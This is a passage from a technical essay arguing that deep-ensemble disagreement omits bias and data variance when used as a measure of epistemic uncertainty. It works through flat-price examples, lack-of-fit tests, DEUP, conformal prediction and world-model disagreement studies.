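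The two commitments strictly contradict each other only if the source never produces the informative input, X = 1. Suppose one training example in 10,000 has X = 1. After n examples, J is still unknown only if none had X = 1, so the expected uncertainty is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ bits. This is 0.90 bits after 1,000 examples and 0.007 bits after 50,000. More data eventually removes the uncertainty, so the two commitments agree in this case. For a version with noisy labels, Young proves that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share with X = 1. A limited number of examples may therefore barely reduce the uncertainty, even though it is reducible in the long run.

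Most practitioners would probably say that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this already makes reducibility depend on which data one allows, as the three categories do. If one allows any data, the definition becomes the same as mutual information. Young adds that much of practice still follows the literal definition. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more from the same source, and researchers validate an estimator by showing that its values fall as the dataset grows. A perfect estimator would fail that test in the two-region example, because the correct value stays at 1 bit.

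New data can even turn noise into epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and the outcome Y are independent fair coin tosses, and a sensor reports whether they differ. Before the report, knowing J would not help predict Y, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about Y is all noise. The report leaves that uncertainty at 1 bit, but knowing J would now determine Y, so the whole bit is mutual information between J and Y, and therefore epistemic.

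### When every member hedges

Young also used the two-region example to test ensembles. In a noisy version, the label at X = 1 matches J with 90% probability. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats, for any number of training examples at X = 0. An ensemble would have the right spread if half its members predicted 90% and half predicted 10%, reflecting the two possible values of J. But a network that has no information about J minimizes its expected log loss by predicting 50%. If every member learns to do this, the spread is zero.

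To check this, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks. Each network received 12 coin tosses, representing the labels at X = 0, and predicted the label at X = 1. Every training step used 256 new tasks, each with its own J. Averaged over ten ensembles, the spread fell from 0.231 nats after 10 steps to 0.00035 nats after 30,000, while the mutual information stayed at 0.368 nats. The early disagreement came from the random starting weights, not from anything the networks had learned about J.

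The lost 0.368 nats is also the reducible error in each of these tasks. If J is 1, the true probability at X = 1 is 90%, so a prediction of 50% has a reducible error of 0.368 nats. Well-trained networks all make this error, whatever their seed or coin tosses, so it is pure bias and its visible share is zero. Mutual information includes this bias, unlike in the straight-line example, but the spread still omits it. The spread can therefore fail as an estimate of mutual information even when the beliefs used to calculate mutual information are correct.

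By Young's general theorem, any continuous measure of disagreement shrinks to zero if training leads every member to the single best prediction given the data. The theorem assumes that the model family contains that prediction and that training reaches it for almost every seed. These assumptions suit networks trained on many different tasks to predict from a new dataset without further training. Their training includes both values of J, and the loss penalizes confident guesses.

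The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all train on one fixed dataset. If every example has X = 0, the training loss does not directly constrain the predictions at X = 1, so members may disagree there. In linear models, the scale of the starting weights then sets the size of the disagreement, as in the earlier two-weight example. Young places practical ensembles between the two extremes, so we can't use the fall to 0.00035 to predict how much a deep ensemble will disagree about a new district. But at both extremes the training procedure determines the spread, and the formula for the spread does not include the mutual information.

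### Using one member or the average

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that whether disagreement is epistemic depends on how people use the ensemble. They reverse the usual roles of model and truth by drawing outcomes from a member's prediction q and calculating the log loss of the true distribution p on them. This loss is high when the member gives substantial probability to outcomes that are rare in reality. Averaged over the members, with q̄ for their average prediction, it is

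E[−Σ q(y) log p(y)] = KL(q̄‖p) + spread + E[H(q)]

The terms are a bias, the entropy-based spread and the average predicted noise. Alamri and colleagues point out that adding only the last two and calling the result "total uncertainty" leaves out the bias.

Suppose two members predict 90/10 and 10/90 and the truth is 90/10. The bias is 0.74 bits, the spread 0.53 and the average predicted noise 0.47, for a total of 1.74. If the user deploys one member at random, the 0.53 bits represents uncertainty about which model the user will have. If the user deploys the average, that uncertainty is gone, and the prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit and the same bias of 0.74. The total is unchanged, but the 0.53 bits is now part of the prediction's entropy, which people conventionally read as noise.

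Alamri and colleagues derive a further decomposition for ensembles, in which sensitivity to the training data adds to the loss and disagreement among members, which they call diversity, subtracts from it. They conclude that the diversity term can be epistemic uncertainty, part of the entropy or a useful property of the ensemble, depending on the situation.

Deploying the average instead of one member can change the size of the error as well as how its parts are labeled. In this example, the total stays at 1.74 bits only because the loss is reversed. Under ordinary log loss, the two members have an average loss of 1.74 bits, while their average prediction has a loss of 1 bit.

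### If the spread was only meant to capture variance

A defender of deep ensembles can accept all of this and reply that the spread was only meant to capture variance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give this reply some support, observing that most analyses assume a correct model family and so ignore approximation error. Measuring that error would require expressing uncertainty about which of many possible families is right, which they consider infeasible in practice. They also argue that approximation error essentially disappears for very flexible models such as deep networks. On this view, it is unfair to criticize ensembles for omitting approximation error, because hardly any method measures it and modern networks have very little of it.

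Even without approximation error, the gap between the trained network and the best one in the family includes estimation bias, data variance and seed variance. Ensemble spread estimates only the seed variance. Limiting the claim to variance would exclude estimation bias, but the spread would still leave out data variance.

Under this narrower claim, a low spread can't be treated as a sign that the model has learned enough. A system that accepts predictions when the spread is low needs separate evidence that bias and data variance are small for those inputs. Good results on a practical task are only partial evidence. As Jiménez and colleagues note, a method may detect unfamiliar inputs well for reasons unrelated to how accurately it measures epistemic uncertainty. They ask anyone who claims to estimate epistemic uncertainty to specify which components the estimate includes.

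The narrower claim also doesn't settle whether to count the bias as aleatoric or epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that if epistemic uncertainty is whatever is not aleatoric, defining one determines the other. A regression ensemble that reports its bias as noise in effect counts that bias as irreducible, even where more sales data or a better training procedure would remove it.

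## Estimating what the spread leaves out

A user needs information beyond the members' predictions to find out how much of an ensemble's reported noise is really bias. Labels that no member trained on show how large the prediction error is. Repeated outcomes at the same input show how much of that error is noise. Data from a different source can reveal errors shared by the training and test labels.

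### Held-out errors and repeated outcomes

Suppose we measure prices in units of 10,000 euros and compare the ensemble mean with held-out sales in one district. The squared error averages 14. The district also has many groups of flats with the same area and age. A model that receives only area, age and district cannot predict the price differences within a group, so the variance within groups estimates the noise. If this variance averages 4, then

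reducible error of the ensemble mean = held-out squared error − noise = 14 − 4 = 10

The spread may still be only 1. By the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, the members' average reducible error is then 10 + 1 = 11, so the visible share is about 9%. Someone who took the spread as the error would expect the averaged prediction to be about 10,000 euros from the best possible one, but the typical distance is about 32,000 euros.

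Statisticians call this comparison a lack-of-fit test. The NIST statistics handbook page *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* describes it as comparing two estimates of the noise, one from the model's residuals and one from repeated measurements alone. If the first is much larger, the model is probably missing something.

*Testing for Lack of Fit*, a chapter of lecture notes, applies the test to 13 specimens of a copper-nickel alloy that spent 60 days in sea water. A straight line predicts the weight lost to corrosion from the iron content and explains 97% of the variance. Its residuals have a standard deviation of 3.06, but weight loss among specimens with the same iron content has a standard deviation of only 1.4. If the true relationship were linear, a discrepancy this large would occur less than 1% of the time. An ensemble of such lines fitted to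 the same data would have zero spread, because least squares has a single solution here.

The classical test uses the training data and corrects for the number of parameters. The correction divides by the number of distinct inputs minus the number of parameters, which is negative for most large networks. Such networks can also fit their training labels almost perfectly, so the comparison needs held-out labels.

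The repeats must be independent draws. If the same flat sells twice, its view is the same both times, so the difference between the two prices leaves out part of the noise. The noise estimate is then too low, and the estimate of reducible error is too high. *Testing for Lack of Fit* gives the same warning about measuring one specimen repeatedly.

The result of 10 is an average over the district. One flat sold for 31.5 when the ensemble mean was 28.1, a squared miss of 11.6, and we can't tell from this sale alone how much of that is noise. Over many sales, noise contributes close to 4 on average. If the misses are roughly normal, a single squared miss has a standard deviation of about 20, while the average over 400 sales has a standard error of about 1. But an average of 10 could mean 10 for every flat, or 100 for the tenth of flats nearest the metro station and zero for the rest.

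Repeated outcomes at one input make it possible to estimate the squared reducible miss there. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, square the difference between the average outcome and the prediction, then subtract the noise remaining in that average. With two outcomes, this equals the product of their misses. Their noise is independent, so on average the product equals the squared reducible miss. If the prediction is 28.1 and two matching flats sell for 29 and 31, the misses are 0.9 and 2.9 and the estimate is 2.6. If the true mean price is 30, the correct value is 1.9², or 3.6. An estimate from one pair is very rough and can be negative, so Lee and Barber combine the estimates from all repeated inputs.

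### When no input occurs twice

If the inputs are continuous, exact repeats practically never occur. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true mean outcome 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, without repeats, these intervals must also contain a new noisy outcome at least 90% of the time. The intervals therefore cannot shrink to zero width as the dataset grows, unless the outcomes have no noise.

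Two very different processes can produce the same data. In the first, outcomes scatter randomly around a smooth curve, so all the scatter is noise. In the second, each input has one fixed outcome, and there are so many possible inputs that a sample almost never includes the same one twice. The scatter is then part of the function itself, and there is no noise. Any interval that is valid in both cases has to be wide enough for the second.

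Lee and Barber found that if M inputs are about equally common, the intervals can shrink when M is much smaller than the square of the sample size n, but not when M is much larger, because the sample then has too few repeated inputs. For example, 10,000 sales spread evenly over a million combinations of area, age and district would include about 50 pairs with the same combination, even though the register would contain fewer than 1% of the combinations. With ten billion combinations, there would probably be no such pair.

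In practice, people assume the function is smooth and treat similar inputs as repeats. This inflates the noise estimate wherever the function changes between neighbours. If the true means of two similar flats differ by 2, perhaps because only one is near the metro station, the pair gives an expected noise estimate of 4 + 2²/2 = 6. If all pairs were like this, the estimated reducible error in the district would fall from 10 to 8. The method would therefore miss some of the error where a network that favours smooth functions has the most bias.

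### Training a second model to predict the error

Lahlou and colleagues turn the comparison into an estimate for each input. Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), has four steps:

1. Train the main model f as usual.
2. Calculate its loss on each example in a held-out set.
3. Train a second model, e(x), to predict this loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the noise, which gives u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

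With squared error, e(x) estimates the noise plus the squared reducible miss, so u(x) estimates the reducible error of f, including its bias. The main model can be an ensemble mean. A system that chooses new examples to label does not need a separate held-out set, because it can test the current model on each new example before adding that example to the training data. The main model then keeps changing, so the second model also takes inputs such as the density of the training data around x and the disagreement among an ensemble's members there.

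Lahlou and colleagues tested whether DEUP ranks images by error. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The classifier made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so the correct prediction for a house number was no for all ten. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual loss was 0.426 for DEUP, 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for dropout. DEUP and the ensemble were equally good at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, each with an area under the detection curve of 93.3%.

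This advantage may come from how the error predictor was trained rather than from including bias. Lahlou and colleagues withheld some CIFAR-10 classes, trained a classifier on the others and recorded its loss on the withheld classes. They then trained the error predictor on these losses, which gave it examples of error on unfamiliar classes that an ordinary ensemble does not get.

They also set the noise to zero in this test, because measuring it would have required a study of how people label the images. The result is evidence that a second model can predict total error, but not that subtracting the noise works. Ranking inputs by total error is reasonable if the noise is similar across them. If the noise varies, an input with a lot of it looks like one where the model has much to learn.

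The subtraction fails if the noise estimate comes from the ensemble. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the expected squared error and the noise estimate at x = 0 were both 0.038, so the subtraction would give zero, even though the squared bias was 0.028. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating the noise from repeated outcomes, as biologists do with replicate experiments, or from the known precision of an instrument. They leave the case where neither is available to future work.

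### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction also uses held-out labels, but to construct intervals for outcomes. In the simplest version that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, the user trains a model on half the data and calculates its absolute errors on the other half. With 99 held-out sales and a target of 90%, the interval extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest error. However poor the model is, if a new sale comes from the same source as the held-out sales, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so the interval contains the outcome at least 90% of the time.

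The guarantee does not separate bias from noise. A model that perfectly predicts the mean of noisy prices gets intervals as wide as those of a model that misses noiseless prices by the same amounts. A better model could narrow the intervals only in the second case. Jiménez and colleagues therefore regard conformal prediction as a complement to estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not a replacement.

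The 90% is also an average over inputs, which Heiss and colleagues point out can hide regions where coverage is too low. Intervals that contained every price in nine equally common districts and none in the tenth would satisfy the guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that nobody can give exact guarantees for each individual input without assumptions about the data. A user can calculate a separate threshold for each district if each has enough held-out sales, but the guarantee is still an average within the district.

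A comparison of coverage can make the spread look worse than it is when the ensemble's intervals leave out noise. *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) reports that intervals from a bootstrap ensemble contained only 65% of test outcomes, against a target of 90%, while the simplest conformal intervals contained 92%. The bootstrap intervals covered only uncertainty about the mean, so they would have fallen short of the target even with a perfect estimate of the reducible error.

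Some methods try to make the distinction that ensemble spread leaves out. *CREDO* (2026) widens conformal intervals where there is little local information and divides their width into a noise part and an epistemic part. The coverage guarantee applies to the whole interval, so it would hold even if the division were wrong.

### If users need only a ranking

Many people use ensemble spread only to rank inputs, such as when choosing which cases to send to a human or which inputs to label, and not to estimate the amount of error. A spread that is ten times too small everywhere would give them the same ranking.

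Whether the order is right depends on how the shared error (squared bias plus data variance) varies between inputs. The table shows the expected error of a five-member average, which is the shared error plus a fifth of the seed variance, in two cases:

| Input | Seed variance | Error if the shared error is 10 everywhere | Error if the shared error is 20, 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10.2 | 20.2 |
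| B | 4 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| C | 9 | 11.8 | 3.8 |

Ranking by spread still gives the correct order when the shared error is constant, but the three errors are so close that the ranking hardly matters. The order is also correct when the shared error rises with the spread, and the ranking is then more useful. In the last column, the shared error falls as the spread rises, and the ranking is completely reversed.

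A small difference in shared error can reverse the order. The seed variances of A and C differ by 8, which contributes a difference of only 8/5 = 1.6 to the error of the five-member average. If the shared error at A exceeds that at C by more than 1.6, A is the riskier input despite its lower spread. With 50 members, the threshold falls to 0.16. The larger the ensemble, the more spread must follow the shared error to rank inputs correctly by the error of the averaged prediction.

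*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how well disagreement tracks error in world models, which predict how an environment will change after an agent's actions. The study used five predictors with different seeds for a simulated running task, all taking their inputs from the same pretrained image network with fixed weights. The rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. In a follow-up, disagreement ranked errors less accurately as either the starting situation or the actions moved further from the training data.

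A user who checked the ranking only on the task policy's data would have concluded that it worked. The cause of the failure is uncertain. When different actions should have led to different futures, the predicted futures differed too little and drifted towards situations from the training data. This drift could make all five predictors wrong in the same way, but it also occurred on the task policy's data, where disagreement ranked errors well.

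Disagreement tracked error better in the study's other world models. Its rank correlation with error was 0.776 in one family of models and 0.417 in another, on tests that included unfamiliar situations and actions. Disagreement can therefore be useful for ranking inputs by error with a particular model and kind of input, but confirming this takes labelled examples of that kind.

The ranking must also suit the decision. Choosing which sales to label requires a ranking by reducible error. Someone deciding which valuations a human should check usually cares about total error, which includes noise. Ranking by spread would make a flat with a noisy but well-understood price look safe.

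### Three recommendations

For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, and using several complementary methods.

They suggest assessing bias through held-out validation or expert knowledge. Held-out validation alone gives the total error, and subtracting the noise leaves the reducible error, which includes variance as well as bias. Suppose the ensemble has five members in the district with a reducible error of 10. The spread of 1 becomes 1.25 after the correction for small ensembles, so the seed contributes 1.25/5 = 0.25 to the reducible error. If training several seeds on several datasets puts the data variance at 3, the squared bias is about 10 − 0.25 − 3 = 6.75. This is approximate because the 10 comes from one training sample, and errors specific to that sample can't be distinguished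 from bias. A user needs only the reducible error of 10 to decide whether to trust the predictions. Separating bias from variance helps in choosing a remedy, since more sales of the same kind would reduce the data variance but might not reduce the bias.

The spread is only a lower bound on the members' average error, and it does not bound the error of the averaged prediction, so a low spread is no reason to trust a prediction. Once held-out labels and repeats give an estimate for the district, the bound adds nothing to it. The spread may still help identify which flats in the district have larger errors, if it ranks them correctly.

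Combining methods helps only if they fail in different places. In the Ghent group's simulation with 100 training points, five of the eight methods gave similar estimates, all less than a quarter of the reference variance.

Vakalis took an equal-weight average of the ensemble's disagreement and a score for distance from the training data. In the models used to develop it, this average ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone, raising the rank correlation by 0.024. With the same weights, it lowered the correlation by 0.020 and 0.028 in the two other model families. DEUP is a more promising way to combine signals because its second model learns from observed errors how much weight to give each one, but it still needs held-out examples that resemble the inputs the system will receive.

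### Errors in both the training and test labels

All these checks rely on the held-out labels being correct, so they miss errors like the 30,000 euros for parking that the register omits in one district. Repeated entries have the same omission, so the lack-of-fit comparison shows no reducible error. DEUP's second model is trained on the same entries and also detects none.

Conformal intervals keep their coverage guarantee only for the prices recorded in the register. For flats with a true mean price of 300,000 euros, the prediction would be 270,000. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, a 90% interval runs from about 237,000 to 303,000 euros. It contains 90% of the recorded prices for such flats but only about 56% of the true ones.

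The error could be found with a small number of contracts from the district. With 16 contracts for similar flats, the average true price would exceed the prediction by about 30,000 euros, with a standard error of 5,000 euros. If a flat is also in the register, comparing its contract with its register entry would be enough to find the missing 30,000 euros. The contracts have to come from the affected district, because those from elsewhere would match the register.
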